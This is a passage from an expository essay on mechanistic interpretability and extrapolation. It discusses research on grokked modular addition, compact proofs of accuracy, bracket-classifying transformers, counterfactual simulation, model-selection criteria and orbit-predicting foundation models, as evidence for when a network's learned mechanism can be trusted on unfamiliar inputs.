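People who study networks avoid part of this circularity. A rat and a human could differ in any respect, but a network uses the same weights on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Researchers can read every weight, record every intermediate number, and change any of them to observe the effect, which biologists can't do with a liver. Even when nobody knows the answer to a question, researchers can compare the steps the network takes on it with those it takes on familiar questions.

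But the same weights can produce a different computation. Networks contain simple units called neurons, many of which output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a tiny network computes

2x + 10 × max(0, x − 5),

where the second term comes from a single neuron. At the checked points from the first section, x = 0 to 5, that neuron outputs zero and the network doubles its input. Researchers could delete the neuron without changing any of the six answers. At x = 8 it outputs 3, and the network's answer is 46 instead of 16.

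Somebody who watches this network only at the checked points will conclude that it doubles numbers, even if they describe every step they saw correctly. Reading the weights would show them the extra neuron and that it starts to matter at 5. Being able to read the weights makes the network much easier to study than nature. But nobody can simply read billions of weights, so researchers usually study a large network by running it on a chosen set of inputs. Their account covers the parts of the network that those inputs engage, and new inputs may engage others.

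### A network that adds by rotation

The trained networks that researchers understand best are very small. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Totals wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 plus 50 is 150, which becomes 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers call this late jump grokking.

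They then worked out how the network adds. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. Its middle layers combine the points for a and b, using the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum that pupils learn at school, and get a point at the sum of the two angles. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

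A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at whole turns, so the correct answer, the c for which a + b − c is a multiple of 113, gets the highest score.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score very close to the maximum. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The table shows three candidate answers for 100 + 50, with the frequencies weighted equally, although the real network gives them somewhat different weights.

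| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made it perform much worse. Removing everything except the five cut its error on the standard training measure by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding slight noise. A sum of cosines of this form accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

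The one-line argument about whole turns proves that an ideal version of this algorithm is right for every pair, including those the network never trained on. The mechanism can also settle a question that tests leave open. Suppose someone receives the finished network without an explanation and tests it only on pairs that add up to less than 113, which is about half of them. The network passes, so they conclude that it does ordinary addition and will answer 150 for 100 + 50. Anyone who has seen the circle will expect 37. More tests on small sums could never distinguish ordinary addition from addition modulo 113, but someone who already knew what to look for could do so by studying the weights for an hour.

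However, the proof applies to the ideal algorithm, which the network only approximates. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 follow the predicted pattern closely and the other 79 do not. We can be sure the real network handles every pair because we can run all 12,769 of them. The network can't use its algorithm beyond those pairs. It has a separate stored entry for each of the 113 numbers, so it can't take 200 + 5 as an input.

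Knowing one network's mechanism is also only a partial guide to another's. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in transformers that differed in layer count and clock size. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points to earlier work on networks without attention, the component that combines information from different positions in a transformer's input. Some of those networks add without using the trigonometric identities. Someone who assumed that every network trained on modular addition rotates numbers would be back in the extrapolator's circle. Even for transformers, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully comprehending how they do modular addition "remains challenging", particularly in theory.

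Knowing the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues detect progress during training that ordinary tests missed. They measured how well the network would do if it used only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs did. The network was building the general method while it still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped when training removed the memorised part. But the researchers could define the measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not forecast when the jump would happen.

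### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A mechanism can also help to prove something about a real network, including the parts that don't fit the ideal. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers that had to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible lists.

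The networks all used much the same method. They gave each number in the list an attention weight, which grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, and then copied the numbers in proportion to their weights. A 40 therefore counts about twelve times as much as a 38. Gross and colleagues used this description to construct computer-assisted proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a given network. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy for three of their 102 proof strategies.

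| What the proof uses | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate parts | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Nearly all of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof shows that if a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the longer mixtures of them, so the computer only has to check the simple lists. The shortest proof goes further by using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Its guarantee is weaker because it cannot assume that the rest of what affects attention is harmless, and must give it the most damaging values possible.

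Such worst cases grow quickly with the number of parts. Suppose ten thousand parts each contribute an error of plus or minus 1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues found the same problem when they simplified several of a network's components separately. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. This might make the method practical for larger networks, but it would give up the certainty of a proof.

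*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025. The prospects for large models are still poor. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and no threshold neurons. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so only the shortest proofs would be feasible, and in the small networks those gave the weakest guarantees.

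A proof of this kind also needs a formal definition of the right answer and a stated mix of inputs. We can formally define "the largest of four numbers", and it may be possible to define whether a very long argument follows the rules of logic. A proof could then cover questions that nobody has time to check one at a time. Nobody can write a similar definition for whether a machine part has hidden damage. The mix of inputs matters because the guarantee is an average over that mix. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only about one list in 7,000 is made up entirely of such numbers, so a network could fail on every such list and still have an excellent average. The guarantee would be useless to someone who needed only those lists, unless they had asked in advance for one that covered their own mix.

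### Predicting which rule a network has learned

We cannot completely analyze most networks, so it matters whether partial knowledge of their mechanisms can predict what they do. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like (()()), and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could get all of these right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, and the researchers kept 1,000 of these for testing.

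All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings but behaved very differently on the new ones. About a quarter always followed the counting rule. About a tenth rejected at least 90 per cent of the badly nested strings, as the nesting rule requires, and many were in between. The networks differed in their number of layers and in weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, but even networks that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples could behave in opposite ways.

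Eighteen of the networks, all with a single layer and no weight decay, judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect the rule comes from a circuit (a group of connected components) that formed early in training and that later training suppressed only on familiar inputs. If so, the circuit is a real counterpart of the extra neuron in the invented network above, and no test on familiar strings would have found it.

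Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would use by looking at its attention on familiar strings only. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which spreads its own weights over the input. A string is badly nested if, at some point, more brackets have closed than opened. The researchers looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where this happened from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings. They predicted that networks with such a head would use the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of the new strings, 68 per cent had such a head.

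The researchers also tested whether examining a network's attention heads was more informative than knowing its training settings. Their score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the test networks had the same settings as networks already examined, the settings alone scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When the test networks had a combination of layers and weight decay that none of the examined networks had, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful on unfamiliar settings, although the heads were a noticeably worse guide there than on familiar ones.

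Li and colleagues then checked whether the heads caused the behaviour that their presence predicted. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 points on average, but the effects on new strings were large. Some networks became worse at applying the nesting rule, while others, which had a different type of head, became better at it. The heads in this second group had therefore been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would follow it. Similarly, a fever reliably indicates an infection even though it helps the body fight it. Li and colleagues defend such predictions as a legitimate goal in themselves, whether or not the heads are part of the mechanism.

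We have reason to trust a sign like this only in the kinds of cases where someone has tested it. Li and colleagues could learn that the heads are associated with the nesting rule because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each rule would classify every new string. They found a similar but weaker pattern in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, where flattening the relevant heads made almost no difference. Someone with one large model and a question that nobody can answer can't check a sign this way. The researchers acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for models in real use.

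### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether they could use a mechanism found on familiar questions to tell which of a model's answers to altered questions were correct. They studied one model of practical size, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights.

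One of the five tasks asks whether an item costs between two given amounts. Earlier research had found that a language model solves it by comparing the price with each limit. To locate an intermediate result such as "the price is above the lower limit", researchers run the model on two questions and copy selected internal numbers from one run into the other. If the output changes exactly as it would if only that result had changed, they have found where the model stores it.

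Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, uses these locations to predict whether the model's answer to a new question is right, without needing the correct answer. They copy the intermediate result from the model's run on the new question into its runs on several questions it is known to answer correctly. If the outputs keep agreeing with what the mechanism requires, the model has probably worked out the intermediate result in its usual way, and they predict that its new answer is right. If the outputs vary, they predict a mistake. This is close to Steel's comparison of steps between species, with the advantage that researchers can experiment on the new case directly.

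They tested this under ten changes that don't affect the task, such as a new currency, a translation or spelling mistakes. The table shows five of them and compares the method with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it gives to its answer. Both columns use the best version of each method. A score is again the chance of ranking correctly, this time a right answer above a wrong one.

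| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
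| Following an instruction, longer input | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. A common alternative is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise correct answers from the model's internal numbers at the last word of the question. On familiar price questions the probe scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency sign was changed. The probe had evidently learned features that correlated with correct answers in the familiar questions but had little to do with how the model produced them.

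This seems to conflict with the result from Li and colleagues, in which attention heads predicted a rule even though some of those heads worked against it. But the two experiments made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many networks and looked for anything that distinguishes those with one rule from those with another, and a side effect can do that. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model, where a feature that the model doesn't use for the task can easily change along with the currency sign while the answer stays the same.

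Huang and colleagues faced an easier kind of extrapolation than the one at issue in the comparison with theories. Their changes did not alter the right answer or the right method, so an answer produced by the usual method was likely to be correct. They also started from a mechanism that other researchers had already found, on questions with known answers.

### What this supports for large models

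The exam task best shows what happens when people understand only a little of the mechanism. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and the model's confidence scored 0.810. With distracting text added, counterfactual simulation did slightly better than confidence, as the table shows. Huang and colleagues conclude that partial understanding is enough to improve predictions. However, the gain was small, and it came from knowing how the model picks an option, which has no bearing on whether its algebra is sound.

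Broader reviews of mechanistic interpretability are cautious about its use on unfamiliar inputs, where people would most like to apply it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compare it with older methods that only identify which parts of an input influenced the output. The limitation they list for mechanistic interpretability is "Poor performance under data distribution shift", and they rate its ability to scale to large models as medium to low. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's insides should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards, and that attention patterns fail every one. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this judgment is too harsh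 for small networks, but they include no comparable evidence for large ones.

One of Lee and colleagues' examples concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers found a feature linked to refusing requests when they analysed a model on chat conversations, but the finding did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. In another, hypothetical example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a particular neuron is active for exactly these people. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "man", and inputs like the training data cannot show which. This is the same underdetermination as in the first section, but the rival accounts here concern a part of the model.

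That ambiguity is easier to resolve than the original one, because a researcher can write a sentence about a female doctor and see how the neuron responds without having to answer any hard question. But somebody must first think of the alternative. A feature that seems to stand for "sound argument" may instead stand for "argument that people find convincing". To separate the two, a researcher would need examples of convincing arguments that are known to be unsound, and nobody can supply those on the hardest questions.

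Experiments that switch off a component can also give a wrong estimate of how much it contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary loss. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so it exaggerates what the silenced one contributes. In language models, researchers can instead underestimate an attention head's importance when they remove it, because later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. A head can therefore look unimportant on familiar inputs but matter a great deal on others, as happened in the bracket networks.

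Hu and colleagues also give some reason for optimism, citing studies in which a circuit's broad algorithm stayed fairly constant across stages of training, tasks and model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. Chemists can predict the melting point of bismuth without following individual atoms, and a description of a network's algorithm may likewise be more useful for extrapolating its behaviour than a list of its parts. Whether the algorithm also stays constant on unfamiliar inputs is a separate question, and the first-bracket networks suggest that it may not.

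For now, knowing a model's mechanism is more useful for finding where it will fail than for certifying where it won't. In a 2026 study mentioned by Li and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns during a counting task, proposed a specific way it could go wrong and built a "visual illusion" to test the idea. Predicting a failure like that requires understanding only one piece of the mechanism correctly, but a guarantee has to account for every piece that a new input might engage. Methods like counterfactual simulation could also warn people when a model stops using the procedure they have studied. But if a model had learned to predict a spring's stretch by doubling the weight on it, these methods would give no warning when the metal began to deform, because the model would still be using the same procedure.

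## Do networks find one law behind many facts, as good theories do?

A stone near the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the centre of the Earth, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8 divided by 3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Astronomers get the same figure from the size of the Moon's orbit and the length of the month. One constant for the strength of the Earth's pull accounts for both the stone and the Moon. This kind of unification is one of the main reasons scientists give for using a theory outside its tested domain.

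Explaining many facts with one law supports extrapolation because facts that share a constant constrain one another. If one law describes both falling stones and the Moon, adjusting it to fit the stones also changes its predictions for the Moon, so a mistake in the law would probably have shown up already. If each had its own rule, we could adjust the rules separately, and we would learn nothing from either about a satellite halfway between.

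A trained network might likewise contain one rule that accounts for all its examples, or several rules that each work for some of them. The two kinds of network can be equally accurate on familiar questions but give quite different answers to new ones.

### Why fewer constants can mean better predictions

Philosophers have often assumed that scientists' preference for simple, unified theories needs a justification from outside the data. The preference can mean several things, such as favoring fewer entities, fewer adjustable constants, fewer extraneous assumptions or a more unified explanation (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*). Forster and Sober (1994) argued that in some cases the data themselves can justify it. They relied on the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 result for estimating how accurately a fitted model will predict new data.

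Akaike's estimate, in the form used here, is

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable constants.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model gives the data when its constants have their best-fitting values, so a higher number means a better fit. Suppose somebody estimates a rod's length by averaging several noisy measurements. Noise in those measurements shifts the average, so the average fits them better than the true length does, by half a unit of log-likelihood on average. It fits a fresh set of measurements worse than the true length does, also by half a unit on average. The fit to the old data therefore exaggerates the fit to new data by one unit for each constant, and subtracting the number of constants corrects for this.

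Suppose astronomers have measured ten bodies that orbit the Sun. From the size and period of each orbit, they can calculate how strongly the Sun pulls. They could use a separate constant for that pull for each body, or use one constant for all ten. The comparison might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Adjustable constants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each body has its own constant | −50 | 10 | −60 |
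| All ten bodies share one constant | −54 | 1 | −55 |

The separate constants fit better, as they must, but the shared constant scores five units higher. Akaike's result therefore predicts that a typical new set of measurements will be about 150 times (e⁵) more probable under the shared constant. The comparison can also favor separate constants. If the shared constant's fit had been −64, its score would have been −65, lower than that of the separate constants, which would suggest that something other than the Sun's pull differs between the bodies.

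This is a good argument for unification, but it concerns new measurements of the same ten bodies. If astronomers discover an eleventh, the model with one constant makes a prediction about it, while the model with ten constants does not. That is an advantage, but the score is not evidence that the prediction will be right.

A pendulum shows how the score can favour the wrong model for an extrapolation. The width of a small swing barely affects how long it takes: a swing of 10 degrees to each side takes about 0.2 per cent longer than a tiny one. Suppose students time a hundred swings of up to 10 degrees, with errors of around 1 per cent, and compare a model in which the time is always the same with one that has an extra constant to let it grow with the width. The extra constant will usually improve the fit by less than the one-unit penalty for adding it, so the simpler model scores better,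 and it will predict further small swings at least as well. But a swing of 90 degrees to each side takes 18 per cent longer than a tiny one, and the simpler model misses this completely.

Statisticians know about this limit. In *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, Moll, Steel and Montgomery point out that the method assumes the same probability distribution generates both the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted. They say this assumption often goes unnoticed, and argue that it is unlikely to hold for some predictions about the future. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, propose new estimates that also apply to points between and beyond the fitted ones. Such estimates still depend on assumptions about how the new points relate to the old, which someone extrapolating may be unable to test.

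The score also depends on how people choose the models they compare. Suppose the astronomers fit their ten separate constants and then write the fitted values into the model as fixed numbers. The model now has no adjustable constants, so its score equals its fit, −50, which is better than either model in the table even though only the description has changed. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, conclude that such scores are reliable only if people have a reason, independent of the current data, to include each candidate. The shared constant passes this test because astronomers already have grounds to think that one Sun pulls on all ten bodies. This fits Norton's view that facts about the subject license an induction, and it suggests that having few constants counts for little without such facts. A review by Dubova and co-authors (2025)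 similarly concludes that parsimony is not a universal guide to scientific progress, and that modellers should use parsimony and complexity as complementary principles.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch explains differently why some theories extrapolate so well. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls the range of cases a theory covers its reach, and argues that theories with great reach are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling the theory.

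Deutsch's example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is periodically sad. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or change the dates of her sadness to match any weather. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees. At 50 degrees north, that one angle puts the noon sun 63 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 17 degrees at midwinter. Level ground there therefore gets about three times as much sunlight at noon in midsummer as at noon in midwinter. The angle also determines how far north someone must go to find a day without sunrise, and it explains why Australia has winter in July. Changing the angle to correct one of these predictions would make the others wrong.

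Deutsch does not think simplicity is what matters, because an explanation as short as "Demeter did it" can still be altered in countless ways (Elton, 2020, *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*).

Newton's law of gravity was very hard to vary, but it was still wrong for Mercury. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the law would account for the unexplained motion of Mercury's orbit if gravity weakened with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same change would turn the Moon's orbit by roughly an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and within about ten years Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. Because the law used the same power for every orbit, its failure was obvious. If astronomers could have chosen a separate power for each planet, they could have fitted Mercury exactly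 and would have had no reason to look for a better theory.

Elton tried to apply Deutsch's idea to neural networks, which he thought extrapolate badly because they are easy to vary. In his own earlier work, a system trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. He also cited a program that played the video game Breakout better than people but failed when somebody moved the paddle 3 per cent higher.

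Elton distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much a model can change internally while making the same predictions, and he suggests measuring it by the number of different models that fit the data equally well. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. In principle, this is the length of the shortest program that would turn the old model into one that reproduces the new data. No general method can compute that length, so he proposes approximating it.

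Neither measure does what Deutsch wanted. Elton acknowledges that variability depends on which alternatives people allow, since enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. Internal variability would also count against some of the best theories. Physicists can write Newton's mechanics in terms of forces or energies, and the two versions make the same predictions but look entirely different. Nobody can measure external variability until the new data arrive, because it describes how well a theory has extrapolated. It therefore can't help someone decide whether to extrapolate to a question without a known answer.

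Elton's conclusion about networks was also too strong. He argued that deep learning will never be capable of some forms of extrapolation because it gradually fits large, flexible models to data. But the network that learned addition modulo 113 was such a model, and gradual fitting led it to a general method. Elton also mentions that larger networks often predict new data of the same kind better than smaller ones, although the classical theory of overfitting suggests the opposite. Counting a network's weights is therefore a poor way to judge how far its predictions can be trusted, and researchers have had to test directly whether a network has found a unifying rule.

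### Accurate orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports the best-known test of this kind. A foundation model is a network that developers train on a general task, usually predicting the next item in a sequence, and then adapt to other tasks. The hope is that a network good enough at prediction will learn the rules that generated the sequence. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where the planets would be. Newton's laws explained the ellipses as well as falling stones, tides and much else. The researchers tested whether a network that could predict as well as Kepler had also learned something like Newton's laws.

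They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could handle positions like words, then trained the transformer, which had 109 million weights, to predict each position from the ones before it. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

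The researchers tested what the network had learned with a procedure they call an inductive bias probe. They give a network a small new task and observe how it fills in unseen cases to see which rules it favours.

In the simplest version, a token starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and a sequence of steps right, steps left and pauses moves it along the line. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 example sequences, each labelled according to its final position, and then ask it to label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of examples. A network that keeps track of position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different labels to sequences that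 end in different places. The probe scores each of these behaviours separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for no information.

Solar systems need a more general version of the test because positions and velocities vary continuously. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which determine what happens next in Newton's theory. The network gave similar answers for orbits that differed greatly in these quantities and different answers for orbits that were nearly the same.

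The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A very simple program did well on the same task. It had the true positions, velocities and masses, and copied the forces from the two most similar cases. So the examples were enough for a learner that started with the right quantities.

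In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible formulas, to look for one that matched the forces the network predicted. They ran the search on five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula each time. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

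| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The search found the correct law in every sample for a comparison program that had the true quantities. The researchers conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had constructed a separate law for each sample, instead of one law for all.

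The claim of separate laws goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when none of the candidates fits well, and small differences in the data can then change which one it selects. So the five formulas might all be poor approximations to a single complicated function. Still, the network's predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law or anything close to it.

Another reason for doubt is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions contains almost no information about that mass, even though the force depends on it. To deal with this in the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest one on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they gave the network the force at two moments in each test orbit, and only the distance changes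 after that. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other. This time the formula was m₁/exp(r), which at least includes a mass and weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Doubling the distance from 10 to 20 times that between the Earth and the Sun should reduce the force to a quarter, and this formula reduces it to about 0.005 per cent.

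### What the networks kept track of

The same study tested several types of network on the line of five positions and on Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces on 64 squares. The Othello networks trained on records of 20 million games, which list the square of each move but don't show the board. All the networks predicted well. Their top prediction was always a legal step on the line, and it was a legal move in Othello about 90 per cent of the time.

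The table shows the probe's scores for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. "Untrained" networks started from random weights and learned only the probe's small tasks.

| Network | Line: same position, same label | Line: different positions, different labels | Othello: same board, same label | Othello: different boards, different labels |
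|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line, training helped the LSTM a great deal, perhaps because its single small memory is well suited to storing a position. The transformer improved on one score and got slightly worse on the other. After training on 20 million Othello games, the transformer was no more likely to use the board on a new task, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Performance on the line also fell as the number of positions increased from two to five.

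The researchers found a good explanation for what the networks did instead, which is that they tended to group together situations with the same legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal next moves, and a network trained only to predict moves doesn't have to distinguish them. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced were frequently exactly those on the real one. On the probe, networks of every type were more likely to confuse two boards, or two positions on the line, when both had the same legal next moves.

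These networks kept the information that their training rewarded and lost some of the rest. Training doesn't penalize an error in a network's representation of the board if it never affects the next move, but the error matters if somebody later asks which player has more pieces. The researchers tested questions like that one, and the networks that scored better on the probe generally learned them better. The probe is therefore more informative than accuracy on the original task for someone who plans to use a network on questions unlike those it trained on.

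The researchers acknowledge that the probe requires someone to supply the correct rules to compare the network with, so it cannot be used in a subject whose rules nobody knows. It also tests the network and the fine-tuning together, so a network might represent the board well and still fail because fine-tuning on 100 examples did not use that representation.

### How to make the force appear

*From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) investigates why the orbit network failed and whether three changes to its design could prevent the failure.

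The researchers first examined how the network from the earlier study represented the bins. When a network starts training, it represents each of the 7,000 bins by a random list of numbers, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. This network had learned that only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its lists of numbers explained 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without knowing the distances. In a simplified experiment, doubling the number of bins meant that the network needed slightly more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map. The researchers avoided the problem by replacing the bins with ordinary numerical coordinates.

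Numerical coordinates had worked less well in the earlier study, and the researchers traced this to accumulating errors. A network predicting fifty steps ahead bases each prediction on the previous one. A small error puts the planet in a position the network was not trained on, which leads to a larger error, and soon the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

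These two changes made the predictions more accurate, but the network still didn't use forces. The remaining change was to shorten the network's context, the number of earlier positions it can use. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one over a short time step h. Approximately,

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. The researchers trained networks with contexts of different lengths, then used linear probes to try to read quantities from the networks' internal numbers. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of these numbers that matches the quantity. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that the best probe accounted for.

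| What the probe looked for | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. A context of two positions covers too little of the orbit for that, and the network learns the force instead. The same type of network, trained on the same type of data, can therefore learn either approach, depending on the context length.

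Networks with long contexts also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating one step at a time. A developer who chose among these networks by accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore have chosen one that resembles Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse. Scientists value Newton's theory more because it also applies to motion that isn't elliptical, and a test on ellipses cannot reveal that advantage.

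The claim that a short context produces a Newtonian network needs some qualification. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration from three successive positions. A network that takes in two positions and accurately predicts the third must contain nearly everything needed to calculate the acceleration, so it is not surprising that a probe can find the force there. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether a network uses the right quantities on new tasks, which is more demanding, and linear probes cannot answer that question.

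The short-context networks were also trained on simpler data, with one planet at a time and a sun whose pull at a given distance was always the same. They could learn how the force changes with distance, but not that it also depends on the sun's mass.

*From Kepler to Newton* speculates that a network with the right mechanism would also extrapolate far beyond its training data. There is reason to expect this to a limited extent. The training orbits keep the planet between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. A network that had learned the force at those distances might correctly predict an object that passes through the same region once and never returns, even though its path is not an ellipse. The network would have no such basis for predicting an object 10 units away, because it has never calculated a force at that distance. Oliver and colleagues' rule applies here too, since the general method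 for taking a step can be trusted further than the particular force the network has learned.

The two-position context also came from the researchers rather than the data. They knew that in Newtonian mechanics the future depends only on present position and velocity, and designed the network accordingly. They are right that this assumption is much weaker than building in the law of gravity, as some earlier systems that recovered physical equations from networks more or less did. Physicists also had good reasons to assume such locality before they knew most of their laws. But nobody knows the equivalent assumption for judging long arguments or predicting what a person is thinking.

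### Simple rules and equally accurate rivals

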